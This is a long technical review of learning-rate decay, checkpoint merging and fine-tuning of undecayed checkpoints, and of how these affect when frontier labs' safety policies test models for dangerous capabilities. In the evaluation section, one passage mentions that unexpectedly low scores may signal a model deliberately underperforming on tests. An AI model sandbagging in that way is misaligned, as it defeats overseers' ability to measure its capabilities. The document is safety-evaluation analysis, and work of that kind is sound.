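During the stable phase, the best of the three merges scored 2 to 4 points higher than the newest checkpoint on the average of all 12 benchmarks. Short Python problems make up a third of that average, and the extended versions reuse most of the same tasks, so the figure depends rather heavily on one skill.

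Once the decay began, the gap narrowed, and the two curves had nearly met by the end of the run, as the valley picture predicts. For a bowl-shaped loss, the benefit of a merge over the average of its checkpoints depends on how far apart they lie in the steep directions, and at a low learning rate they lie close together. Nvidia still chose a 500-billion-token merge as the final base model. After a similar run, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, instead chose an ordinary checkpoint for Soofi S, a German-English model that shares its design with Nvidia's smaller Nemotron 3 Nano. They used the last checkpoint from a stretch of about 1.6 trillion tokens at a constant low learning rate.

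Nvidia estimates that merging could save about 4 trillion tokens of training, or 16% of pretraining computation. It assumes that a developer would otherwise run two decays of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of 0.5 trillion. Few developers would need branches that long just to track progress. Four branches as long as those in LLM-jp-4's first phase would use 0.84 trillion tokens, about 3% of Nvidia's run. Even so, a developer can repeat a merge at every checkpoint, while running real decays that often would take far too much computation. Merging mostly requires storage and testing. At two bytes per weight, 20 checkpoints of Nemotron 3 Super take up about 4.8 terabytes, and testing three merges alongside each checkpoint quadruples the number of evaluations.

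The 2-to-4-point gain shows that the newest checkpoint's scores understated the model's capability, but it doesn't show how accurately the merges estimated the decayed model. Nvidia reports no real decays from the stable phase of this run, so the merges can't be compared with a decayed checkpoint at, say, 10 trillion tokens.

### Why long windows are harder

Nvidia did compare merges with real decays on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Merging beat decay over a window of about 500 billion tokens but had no advantage at 1 trillion or 1.5 trillion. Nvidia concludes that a long real decay can match or surpass a merge. It tried only one set of merging weights and one checkpoint spacing, so better merges might still do well over long windows.

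There is good reason, though, to expect a merge to estimate the decayed model less well as the window grows. A decaying run soon moves closer to the river and calculates its next gradients there, while a merge can only rescale changes that the main run made from higher up the walls. The two sets of gradients may be similar over a short window, but the differences add up. A bend in the river adds to the error, because the average of points along a curve does not lie on the curve.

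Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *QAM*, prove that checkpoints alone do not contain enough information to remove this error. They construct two loss surfaces on which ordinary gradient descent passes through the same checkpoints, but a run with shrinking steps ends at a different point on each. Any formula that uses only the checkpoints gives the same answer for both surfaces, so it is wrong for at least one.

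The error of their method, also called QAM, scales with the step size as well as the proof allows. QAM treats each change's share w as the probability of keeping that change, independently of the others. A checkpoint's weight is then the probability of keeping exactly as many changes as separate it from the first checkpoint. For the four-checkpoint linear example, the weights are 9%, 41%, 41% and 9%, compared with 25% each under WSM. These weights reproduce the decayed result exactly if the loss is quadratic and the gradients have no noise.

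Wang, Kong and colleagues tested both sets of weights on public checkpoints of SmolLM3 and the 9-billion-parameter OpenEuroLLM-Prelude. Over windows of about 0.4 trillion tokens, the two methods differed little. Over windows of 1.4 to 1.56 trillion tokens, QAM did better in 29 of 36 comparisons. In mathematics it led by 9 to 11 points on SmolLM3 and by more than 32 on Prelude, partly because the WSM merge of Prelude failed at generating answers. An evaluator who tested only that merge would have badly underestimated the model, so the newest ordinary checkpoint is worth testing too.

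Some of QAM's advantage may come from using fewer checkpoints. To imitate a linear decay with 40 checkpoints, QAM puts about 95% of the weight on the middle ten. When the researchers let WSM use whichever window and decay shape suited it best, QAM's lead on GSM8K shrank to about 2 points. They didn't compare either method with a real decay, so we can tell which merge scores higher but not which better predicts the decayed model.

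### Choosing the best score and smoothing the curve

Reporting the best of three merges biases the score upwards. If the three were equally good and their average scores had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest would be about 0.4 points too high on average. Nvidia's bias is probably smaller, because its windows overlap and their errors should be similar. The bias can't account for a gain of 2 to 4 points, but it could matter in a close comparison, particularly if the other model is evaluated only once. A developer can avoid it by fixing the window in advance, or by choosing the window on some benchmarks and reporting the score on others.

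Merging also makes progress look steadier. Wang, Tian and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how consistently scores rose during training. It is 1 if every later score is higher and around 0 if the order is random. On MATH it was 0.07 for single checkpoints, 0.39 for merges of four and 0.74 for merges of eight. On MMLU it barely changed. Less noise is one reason for the increase on MATH. Another is that successive merges share most of their checkpoints, seven out of eight in the merges of eight, so their scores are likely to be close even if both are poor estimates of the decayed model. This overlap makes a smooth curve weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate.

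Merging could in principle correct misleading rankings like the one in ArchSpace, where noise hid the progress of runs with high learning rates. In one test by Wang, Tian and colleagues, merging separated curves that had kept crossing, for models trained on mathematics, code and general knowledge. They didn't check whether the merged rankings matched those of decayed models, and ArchSpace's 11 runs would be a good way to test this.

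### Data the model has not processed yet

An average of past checkpoints can't include the effect of later data. Nvidia switched to a mix with more high-quality text at 20 trillion tokens, exactly when the decay began. A merge just before that point could at best estimate a model decayed on the old mix, while the actual model then trained on 5 trillion tokens of the new one. The merge would have the same limitation as OLMo 2's decay on the old data, which showed none of the GSM8K gain.

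Merging did not avoid the extra training in Tian and colleagues' main comparison either, because both branches trained on the 400 billion tokens of new data. It replaced only the falling learning rate. Merging's advantage over decay was larger on the new data than on the original data. This may be because a model learns more from new data while the learning rate stays high, and merging then removes the noise. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* found that models did learn more from new data when decay was delayed briefly.

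A developer who already knows the final data mix can reasonably forecast the decayed model by starting a side run on that mix at the full learning rate and merging its checkpoints. This takes as much computation per token as a decayed branch. But the side run's length doesn't have to be set in advance, so the developer can test it after 50 billion tokens, extend it if the scores are still rising, and continue the main run from it if the new data works well.

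## Fine-tuning models that were never decayed

Merging checkpoints and decaying a branch both approximate a finished base model, but few people use base models directly. A developer can also fine-tune an undecayed checkpoint and test the result. When a checkpoint does badly on a test, this helps show whether it lacks the ability or has it but fails to show it, which can't be determined from base scores alone.

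A model can have an ability that its behavior doesn't show. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) studied models that seemed to have lost an ability after fine-tuning on another task. Further fine-tuning brought it back, even at a learning rate so low that the weights hardly changed. *Amuro and Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) fine-tuned many checkpoints of one small model and found that pretraining had improved it in ways that showed only after fine-tuning. In the river-valley picture, noise hides some of an undecayed checkpoint's progress, so fine-tuning might reveal that progress too.

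### Seven schedules, before and after fine-tuning

The main evidence comes from *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. At each size, one run kept its learning rate at 0.0003 after warmup. The other six combined three schedules (WSD with a decay over the last 25% of training, cosine and linear) with two final learning rates (zero and 10% of the peak). The 1B models trained on about 350 billion tokens. The paper reports 500 billion for the 8B models, but its step count and batch size multiply to 1 trillion, so one of the figures is probably wrong by a factor of two.

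They then fine-tuned every model for one pass through Tülu 3, a public mix of prompts and answers. They tried a wide range of learning rates and kept the one that did best on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares the fine-tuned model's answers to open-ended instructions with a reference model's answers. The score after fine-tuning averages AlpacaEval, MMLU and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The score before fine-tuning averages seven other tests, including HellaSwag and ARC.

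| Measure | Constant rate | WSD, decay to zero | Best of the six decayed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, validation loss | 2.431 | 2.360 | 2.360 (WSD to zero) |
| 1B, before SFT | 58.0 | 58.5 | 59.7 (linear to zero) |
| 1B, after SFT | 54.4 | 53.1 | 54.1 (WSD to 10%) |
| 8B, validation loss | 2.119 | 2.005 | 1.992 (linear to zero) |
| 8B, before SFT | 66.3 | 67.1 | 67.1 (WSD to zero) |
| 8B, after SFT | 55.0 | 53.6 | 53.9 (linear to zero) |

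Yano and colleagues compare the undecayed model with whichever decayed model did best on each measure. Before fine-tuning, the undecayed model's loss was 0.071 higher at 1B and 0.127 higher at 8B, and its test average was 1.7 and 0.8 points lower. After fine-tuning, it was ahead by 0.3 and 1.1 points. The best decayed model differs between measures, so no single decayed 1B model was 1.7 points ahead before fine-tuning and 0.3 behind after it.

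The WSD run that decayed to zero is a better comparison for the effect of decay, because its schedule matched the constant run's until the last quarter. Decay put it 0.5 and 0.8 points ahead of the constant run before fine-tuning, but it was 1.3 and 1.4 points behind afterward.

The reversal did not extend to MMLU, where the WSD models still scored higher after fine-tuning, by 0.8 points at 1B and 1.0 at 8B. The undecayed models offset this with higher scores on AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA, so they seem to have become better at answering in the desired way without gaining factual knowledge.

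### Adding a mid-training stage

In a second experiment, Yano and colleagues pretrained models on OLMo 2's web mix and then mid-trained them on its richer mix, for 150 billion tokens at 1B and a stated 225 billion at 8B. During mid-training, they kept the learning rate where pretraining had left it or lowered it to zero. The table shows four of the 8B models. The averages after SFT cover seven tests, and the last column excludes GSM8K from them.

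| Rate in pretraining, then in mid-training | Average before SFT | GSM8K before SFT | Average after SFT | GSM8K after SFT | Average after SFT, without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, then constant | 62.4 | 52.8 | 44.7 | 54.7 | 43.0 |
| Constant, then to zero | 64.5 | 53.9 | 42.2 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| WSD to 10%, then constant | 59.5 | 42.4 | 43.7 | 47.3 | 43.1 |
| WSD to 10%, then to zero | 59.0 | 39.7 | 42.5 | 40.9 | 42.8 |

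In Yano and colleagues' results, the model trained without any learning-rate decay again scored highest, 1.1 points ahead of the best alternative. Without GSM8K, the model with decay only in mid-training comes out slightly ahead. At 1B, the undecayed model led by 0.8 points, and about a third of that lead came from GSM8K.

A larger effect appears before fine-tuning. Models whose learning rate had already fallen to 10% when the good data arrived scored at least 5 points lower after mid-training than the model whose rate decayed during mid-training, and the worst of the cosine models scored 10 points lower. These models probably learned less from the new data because their steps were small. This result supports delaying decay more than it supports skipping it.

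Yano and colleagues also trained 1B models on 2 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the undecayed model scored 0.7 points higher than the decayed one. The lead was 1.4 points when the models went through a further 500 billion tokens of mid-training before fine-tuning, and about four-fifths of that lead came from GSM8K.

### Why a sharper minimum might adapt less well

Yano and colleagues attribute the reversal to sharpness. Fine-tuning moves the weights away from where pretraining left them, and the move costs more where the loss curves steeply. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues write the rise in pretraining loss as approximately

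½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction)

For the same move, twice the curvature means twice the damage.

The one-dimensional valley shows why decay might increase curvature. Each step multiplies x by (1 − ηh), so training can settle only where the curvature h is below 2/η. Cutting the learning rate tenfold raises that limit tenfold. The limit is exact only for plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, and AdamW changes it, but a lower rate should still let a model settle where the curvature is higher.

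The measurements roughly fit this explanation. Yano and colleagues estimated that the total curvature over all weights was about two to three times as high in their decayed 1B models as in the undecayed one. Sharper models also tended to score lower after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.71. With only seven models, a correlation that strong would turn up by chance about 7% of the time.

Larger models show the same timing. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights of public checkpoints and measuring how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B, which both used WSD, sharpness stayed flat during the stable phase and rose steeply once decay began. SmolLM3 checkpoints from the decay phase also lost more general ability when fine-tuned than earlier ones did. The researchers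 say the evidence linking decay to sharpness is correlational.

These results suggest another explanation for the finding in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) that longer pretraining can make models worse after fine-tuning. That finding came from fine-tuning checkpoints of three open models. Rofin and colleagues argue that the falling learning rate, more than the extra tokens, made the later checkpoints fragile.

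### Shorter decays and flatter models

Watts and colleagues trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens with WSD, using decays of different lengths, and fine-tuned the resulting models on code at many learning rates. A decay over 20% of the run gave the best base model. But for any given loss on code, the models with shorter decays kept more of their pretraining performance, and the model with the shortest decay tried, 5% of the run, kept the most.

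This is good evidence that the best decay length for a base model can be too long for a model that will be fine-tuned. It doesn't show that skipping the decay would be even better, because every run included one. The short decays probably worked by keeping the model in a flatter region of the loss landscape, but this isn't established, because the experiments measured curvature for different optimizers and peak learning rates but not for different decay lengths.

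Watts and colleagues' experiments with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) complicate the case for skipping decay. SAM calculates each gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current weights, which steers training away from narrow minima. They ran the 50-billion-token mid-training of OLMo 2's 1B model twice, once with AdamW and once with SAM, and decayed the learning rate linearly both times. The SAM model scored 0.3 points lower before fine-tuning, but it then lost 31% less of its general performance when fine-tuned on mathematics and 35% less when fine-tuned on Tülu 3. It showed no improvement when fine-tuned on music data. So SAM can make a model less fragile even when the learning rate decays, but it requires about twice the computation per step during mid-training.

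They also rounded the weights of both models to 4 bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. GSM8K fell from 44.0 to 21.6 for the AdamW model and from 42.5 to 35.2 for the SAM model, while most other scores dropped by only a few points. So GSM8K seems unusually sensitive to small changes in the weights, which may be why it dominated Yano and colleagues' mid-training results.

### How much weight the reversal can bear

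The leads of 0.3 and 1.1 points in the first experiment could easily be chance. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and TruthfulQA 817 questions, so the three-test average has a standard error of roughly 0.75 points before counting variation between training runs. But the undecayed model came first in all six of Yano and colleagues' comparisons, each time against the best of several decayed models, which had more chances to score high by luck. Decay probably adds little or nothing to the scores they measured after fine-tuning, though it is less certain that decay lowers them.

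Fine-tuning may also have served as a decay phase, on instruction data, for the undecayed models. It used a cosine schedule that ended at zero, and both undecayed models in the first experiment did best with a starting learning rate of 0.0003, the same as their pretraining rate. Most of the decayed models did best at 0.0001, as one would expect if sharper models need smaller steps.

In the 8B mid-training experiment, the undecayed model and the one that decayed only in mid-training both did best at a fine-tuning rate of 0.000001. That is a three-hundredth of the pretraining rate, so fine-tuning probably did little to reduce the noise in the undecayed model, which trailed the other by 0.5 points on the tests other than GSM8K. This single comparison is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that an undecayed model catches up when fine-tuning gives it a proper decay. Fine-tuning the undecayed models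 at a constant rate would test this more directly.

EvoLM is a clearer counterexample. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned every model before testing it on MATH, and their nearly undecayed 40-billion-token checkpoint still did much worse than the complete run. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always close such gaps, though data repetition may explain part of this one.

Yano and colleagues also tested a narrow range of abilities, with no programming after fine-tuning and no long tasks in which a model acts over many steps. They stopped at SFT, so it is unknown whether the reversal would persist after reinforcement learning.

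### Flat base scores and the choice of protocol

*No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) reports tests of fine-tuned checkpoints from a much longer run. Its mixture-of-experts model has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The learning rate was constant at 0.0005 until about 11.5 trillion tokens, so all checkpoints up to then were undecayed. The developers tested many of them before and after fine-tuning on the same 6.3 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, science and code.

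| Stretch of training | Average before SFT | Average after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1T to 7T tokens | 60.96 → 60.76 | 65.34 → 66.83 |
| 8.1T to 11.5T tokens | 64.59 → 65.21 | 70.54 → 72.93 |

Someone watching only the base scores could have concluded that training had stalled. The rank correlation between checkpoints' average scores before and after fine-tuning was 0.80 for 13 checkpoints from the first 7 trillion tokens, but only 0.44 for ten later ones. Some of the disagreement is noise or a difference in subject matter, because the two averages cover different benchmarks and the developers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once.

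Factors other than the learning-rate schedule can also make base scores a poor guide to how models rank after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that models pretrained with stronger weight decay performed better after fine-tuning, and that the best base model was not always the best fine-tuned model.

The developers of the 30B model also found that a checkpoint's score depended on the protocol, meaning the way a test presents questions and scores answers. A test can compare the probabilities the model gives to possible answers, have it write an answer with no examples, or show it a few solved examples first. On HumanEval, the protocol that gave the highest score changed during training. The developers therefore tried every available protocol on each checkpoint and kept the best score for each benchmark.

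Suppose an early checkpoint solves 30% of the problems without examples and 45% with them, and a later one solves 50% without examples and 46% with them. The score rises 20 points without examples but only 1 point with them. Each checkpoint's better score rises 5 points, from 45% to 50%. Much of the 20-point gain therefore came from the later checkpoint no longer needing examples to understand the task.

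The same problem may affect Yano and colleagues' GSM8K results. They tested models with eight solved examples in the prompt before fine-tuning but only one afterwards. Before fine-tuning, the 8B model whose learning rate decayed in mid-training scored 53.9, and the undecayed model scored 52.8. After fine-tuning, the decayed model scored 34.5 and the undecayed model 54.7. The decayed model may have lost some mathematical ability, or it may have come to depend on the extra examples. Testing both fine-tuned models with eight examples would help to distinguish these explanations.

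Taking the best of several protocols biases the result upward, just as taking the best of several merges does, and an evaluator can avoid this bias in the same way. The result is still only a lower bound, because an untried protocol might have done better.

### What a fine-tuned score can establish

If an undecayed checkpoint solves new problems after fine-tuning, its weights and the fine-tuning data are enough to produce the ability, whatever the checkpoint scored before. But success alone doesn't show that the checkpoint already had the ability, because fine-tuning can also teach it. OLMo 2's GSM8K score rose by 35 points in a microanneal of less than 0.6 billion tokens, a tenth of the number used to probe each checkpoint of the 30B model.

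Varying the amount of fine-tuning data helps to tell the two apart. *No Second Run* fits scores with

score = b + k × log₁₀(N/N₀)

where N is the amount of fine-tuning so far, N₀ is the amount at the first test, b is the score at that point and k is the gain from each tenfold increase. If N₀ is only a few hundred examples, a high b suggests that the model mostly needed to learn what the test wanted. A low b with a high k looks more like new learning. The developers have used the formula only to compare different models, but nothing prevents its use on checkpoints. Giving a much earlier checkpoint the same fine-tuning would be a useful control, since an equally good result there would suggest that the fine-tuning data had taught most of the skill.

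*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses subsets of a few hundred examples to forecast when larger models will acquire an ability. It uses checkpoints from one run instead of separately trained models, assuming that models with equal pretraining loss perform similarly even after fine-tuning. That assumption is risky when the learning rates differ. Yano and colleagues' undecayed 8B model had a loss 0.127 higher than the best decayed model but did at least as well after fine-tuning.

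Failure is harder to interpret because the fine-tuning may have been too short, its learning rate may have been too high or too low, or the remaining noise may have been too large for a long task. Evaluators can rule out some of these explanations by also fine-tuning a decayed branch or a merge from the same point.

Even careful fine-tuning will not show what later pretraining data would add. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports short fine-tuning runs on one fixed set of examples, starting from successive checkpoints of a model for mathematics and search. Between the end of general pretraining and the end of mid-training, the fine-tuned score rose from 35.8 to 74.1 on MATH-500 and from 44.2 to 72.6 on MMLU. The last checkpoint had three passes through the examples and the earlier ones had two, but the extra pass is unlikely to explain gains that large. MiniCPM's doubled fine-tuning showed that more fine-tuning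 is a poor substitute for the missing data. To estimate the released model's scores, a developer would have to fine-tune a side run that had already trained on the final data mix.

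## Safety-evaluation rules: when to test a model still in training

A decayed branch or fine-tuned side run takes time and computation, so a developer has to choose when to make one. For the largest models, published safety policies partly determine the timing. They can require dangerous-capability tests after a certain increase in training computation, after a set period, or at a particular stage of development. These tests check whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack on its own.

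### How the triggers changed

The early policies scheduled tests partly by growth in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase, even in the middle of a run, and also every three months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

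The intervals mattered because a test result could stop a run. Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. OpenAI's beta framework ruled out further development of any model whose risk was still "critical" after mitigations.

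Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, kept the fourfold threshold but allowed six months between tests. Anthropic had adopted the six-month interval in 2024 to avoid rushed testing, after missing a three-month deadline by three days.

Neither company's current timing rules contain a compute multiple. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report, including capability evaluations, every three to six months. The report covers all publicly deployed models, plus any model in internal use whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly higher risks of these kinds than any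 it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires tests before deployment for every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and for internal agents that substantially extend what its models can do. OpenAI commits to testing "an appropriate checkpoint during development" only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI was still applying the 2025 version to its Astra model in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU requirements, also requires evaluations before deployment and allows risk assessment at any point in a model's life.

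| Policy | Compute trigger | Time trigger | Stage trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold growth | 3 months | – |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Twofold growth | – | Before, during and after training |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold growth | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Fourfold growth | 6 months | – |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | – | Deployment; earlier if forecasts justify it |
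| Anthropic, 2026 | – | Risk report every 3–6 months | Public or internal deployment |

Google DeepMind dropped its numerical triggers for testing too. The February 2025 version of its safety framework promised regular tests of the company's most powerful models and of any model that might show an exceptional jump in capability. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to run light tests, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points they define themselves. These can be based on time, training compute, development stage or other factors.

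None of these timing rules mentions learning-rate decay. Neither does *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The report does discuss the general problem, calling extrapolation from early checkpoints "challenging". It says some developers are exploring tests on a checkpoint close to the final model, followed by automated checks that later changes stay within bounds, but that these techniques are not yet reliable.

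### A fourfold rule in a 25-trillion-token run

A run like that of Nemotron 3 Super has 20 trillion tokens before the learning-rate decay and 5 trillion during it. For a model of fixed size, computation grows roughly in proportion to tokens, so it grows only 25/20 = 1.25 times during the decay. If a rule requires a test each time computation grows fourfold, and the last test was at 5 trillion tokens, the next comes at 20 trillion, on the last checkpoint before the decay. The one after that would come at 80 trillion, but the run ends at 25 trillion.

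Under a sixfold rule, the test at 5 trillion tokens would be the last, because the next would not be due until 30 trillion. A twofold rule would add tests at 10 and 20 trillion tokens but would also miss the decay.

If the decay takes up a share d of the run, computation grows by a factor of 1/(1 − d) while it lasts. A rule that triggers at every m-fold increase is certain to trigger during the decay only if

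d ≥ 1 − 1/m

A twofold rule guarantees a test during the decay only if the decay covers at least half the run, and a fourfold rule only if it covers at least three-quarters. With a shorter decay, whether a test falls within it depends on when the previous test took place. If the previous test is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a fourfold rule triggers during the decay in the example is log 1.25/log 4, or about 16%. The chance is 32% for a twofold rule and 12% for a sixfold one. A test during the decay might still come before most of the gain.

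Time limits have a similar weakness. Suppose the run takes five months at a steady speed, so the decay takes one month. Testing every three months gives a one-in-three chance that a test falls during the decay, and testing every six months gives a one-in-six chance.

Whether decay triggers a new test can depend on how the developer measures effective compute. Counting arithmetic operations gives the factor of 1.25. Anthropic's 2023 policy instead proposed tracking model capabilities, for instance through the loss on a test set, so a drop in loss during decay would count as growth. In the worked example for Tissue and colleagues' formula, a 60,000-step run begins its decay at step 54,000. The checkpoint just before decay has about the same predicted loss as a finished run of 26,000 steps with an equally long decay. By this measure, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.3 during a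 decay that adds only 11% more tokens, which would trigger a twofold rule but not a fourfold one.

The example doesn't show that either company would have released a finished model without testing it. In its beta framework, OpenAI also promised to test models after training, and Anthropic's policy had the time limit. Neither company publishes the learning-rate schedules of its current models, so outsiders can't tell how large the problem would be for them, though it would be smaller with a cosine schedule.

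### What a test before deployment leaves open

A rule that ties testing to deployment avoids missing the gains from annealing, since a deployed model has normally been through its learning-rate decay. But by then the model already has the abilities being tested for, and some risks start earlier. The Frontier Model Forum's report gives two examples: a model that can act autonomously might do something unexpected even in a controlled setting, and sophisticated attackers might steal the weights during training.

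OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for its highest capability level, Critical, whether or not the company plans a release. At that level in cybersecurity, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. A developer who relied on a low score from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate was decayed could train past that level in the last few weeks without noticing.

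OpenAI initially thought that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. After further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached it, making Astra the first model to do so.

An undecayed checkpoint's score can also understate the capability available to someone who steals the model. Evaluations under OpenAI's framework are meant to approximate the full capability that an attacker could extract. An attacker who stole several checkpoints from the stable phase could merge them without any training, and one who stole a single checkpoint could finish it with a short decay. The security around an undecayed checkpoint should therefore match what the model could do after decay.

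According to the Forum's report, automated comparisons with earlier models take a few days, and assessments that involve experts take anywhere from a few days to a couple of weeks. The five-month example run processes about 2.3 trillion tokens in two weeks, so results for the checkpoint at 20 trillion could arrive when the decay is nearly half over.

The report recommends lighter tests during training as "leading indicators", which can reveal an unusual jump early. A jump during the decay phase may be normal, so evaluators should compare it with the decay phase of an earlier model, not with the last few weeks of the same run. The report also treats unexpectedly low scores as a possible sign of a faulty test or of a model that is deliberately underperforming. Evaluators should first check for a high learning rate, which is a more benign explanation.

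### What each remedy costs and misses

The table compares five remedies for the example run.

| Remedy | Extra training | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decayed branch of 0.5T tokens at each test | 2% of the run each time | Gains from a longer decay or from data not in the branch |
| Merged checkpoint | None | Gains from later data; some merges also fail |
| Light fine-tuning on about 6B tokens | 0.02% each time | Gains hidden by remaining noise; gains from later data |
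| Safety margin from earlier runs | None, if those runs had branches | Effects of new data, a new model size or a different decay |
| Full test after decay, before any use | None, but up to two weeks' delay | Any warning before the ability exists |

A decayed branch is the most direct remedy, but a fourfold rule that triggered at 1.25, 5 and 20 trillion tokens would require three of them, adding 6% to the training. Evaluators would learn little about the final model from the first branch. The one at 20 trillion would partly repeat the decay that the main run was about to begin, although it would give evaluators an early look for a tenth of the tokens.

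Merging checkpoints takes so little compute that a developer could test a merged model at every scheduled evaluation, along with the newest ordinary checkpoint in case the merge fails. Light fine-tuning takes nearly as little. A high score after fine-tuning matters for safety even if the fine-tuning taught the model some of the skill, because an attacker could fine-tune it the same way.

Nobody has a reliable way to set a safety margin, which might otherwise be the simplest remedy. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed a test would stay below the dangerous level even with six times the effective compute. That would easily cover the factor of 2.3 in the worked example. But Anthropic (2026) describes a 2024 review which found that the company had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not predict the buffer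 with confidence, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. Some of its evaluations had also left out basic methods for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. An undecayed checkpoint tested without those methods would score too low, both because its learning rate had not yet been annealed and because the test did not bring out its full ability.

The EU code also calls for safety margins, which have to allow for capability gains after the assessment. A single margin for all abilities would work badly. During OLMo 2's mid-training, the 7B model gained 4 points on MMLU and 43 on GSM8K, so a 10-point margin would have been too large for MMLU and far too small for GSM8K. Developers would do better to measure a separate margin for each kind of test and remeasure it whenever they change the data planned for the decay phase.

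These comparisons rest on experiments that measured loss and general benchmarks, so applying them to dangerous capabilities takes some extrapolation. Scores on multiple-choice virology questions may rise modestly when the learning rate falls, as MMLU scores do. A cyberattack takes many steps, so its success rate could rise much more. Researchers could check the first guess with fairly little compute by running WMDP on public checkpoints from before and after a decay. WMDP is a public set of questions on biological, chemical and cyber risks, and the Forum's report lists it among commonly used tests.

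A full test after decay should be compulsory before any internal use, because it is the only remedy that measures the finished base model itself. Anthropic's 30-day limit starts when the company determines that a model already in internal use poses greater risks, so it doesn't by itself guarantee a published analysis before use begins. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review process before internal deployment, which would be a natural place for such a test. The EU code would need no amendment, because it already lets developers use a development stage as a trigger, and the end of decay could be one.

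### One schedule for the example run

The following schedule is inferred from the evidence on decay, merging and fine-tuning. No developer is known to use it, and the exact token counts matter less than the order of the steps. It assumes a one-minus-square-root decay to zero, a five-month run and a switch to better data at 20 trillion tokens.

| Tokens | Learning rate | What to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
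| 5T | 100% | Newest checkpoint, merge and a 0.25T decayed branch, with automated tests | Measure how closely the merge matches a real decay |
| 10T | 100% | Newest checkpoint and merge, with automated tests | Track progress cheaply |
| 17T | 100% | 0.5T decayed branch on the planned final data, lightly fine-tuned, with full tests | Get a forecast before the main decay |
| 20T | 100% | Newest checkpoint and merge, with automated tests | Check for changes since the forecast |
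| 21.25T and 22.5T | 50% and 29% | Newest checkpoint, with automated tests | See whether scores have passed the forecast |
| 25T | 0% | Finished base model, as it is and fine-tuned, with full tests | Decide on safeguards before any use |

The branch at 17 trillion tokens is the most useful. It would take about three days with the same number of GPUs as the main run. If the main run paused for the branch and then continued during two weeks of testing, the results would arrive at about 19.3 trillion tokens, shortly before the decay. The developer could then strengthen security, change the data or postpone the decay. Postponing is fairly easy in a WSD run, though further training at the full learning rate would still add to the capability gains a later decay could produce.

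This forecast would probably still be too low, because the branch trains on only a tenth as many tokens of the new data as the real decay does. The developer should add a margin based on how far an earlier model's short branch scored below its finished version. If automated scores at 21.25 or 22.5 trillion tokens already exceed the forecast, the developer should pause training and run the full tests on that checkpoint rather than wait until the end.

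The two branches use 0.75 trillion tokens, or 3% of the run. Constantin reports a compute overhead of about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring system. The two percentages may not be of the same total, but the compute for the branches seems in line with what a developer might already use for safety. A team without enough compute for both branches should drop the one at 5 trillion tokens.

### Does post-training make this unnecessary?

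Post-training may now add more to a model's abilities than decay does, so one could reasonably argue that only later tests matter. OpenAI's 2025 framework cited advances in reasoning, which could bring new capabilities with less training than before, as a reason for updating its rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run is continued. This trigger is also tied to a training stage, and it normally applies after the base model's decay is over. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also arranges safeguards by stage, from sandboxes during research to protection against misuse after release.

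The argument holds for deployment decisions. A forecast from a pretraining checkpoint cannot replace tests of the model people will use, so a developer who can run only one full round of tests should save it for that model.

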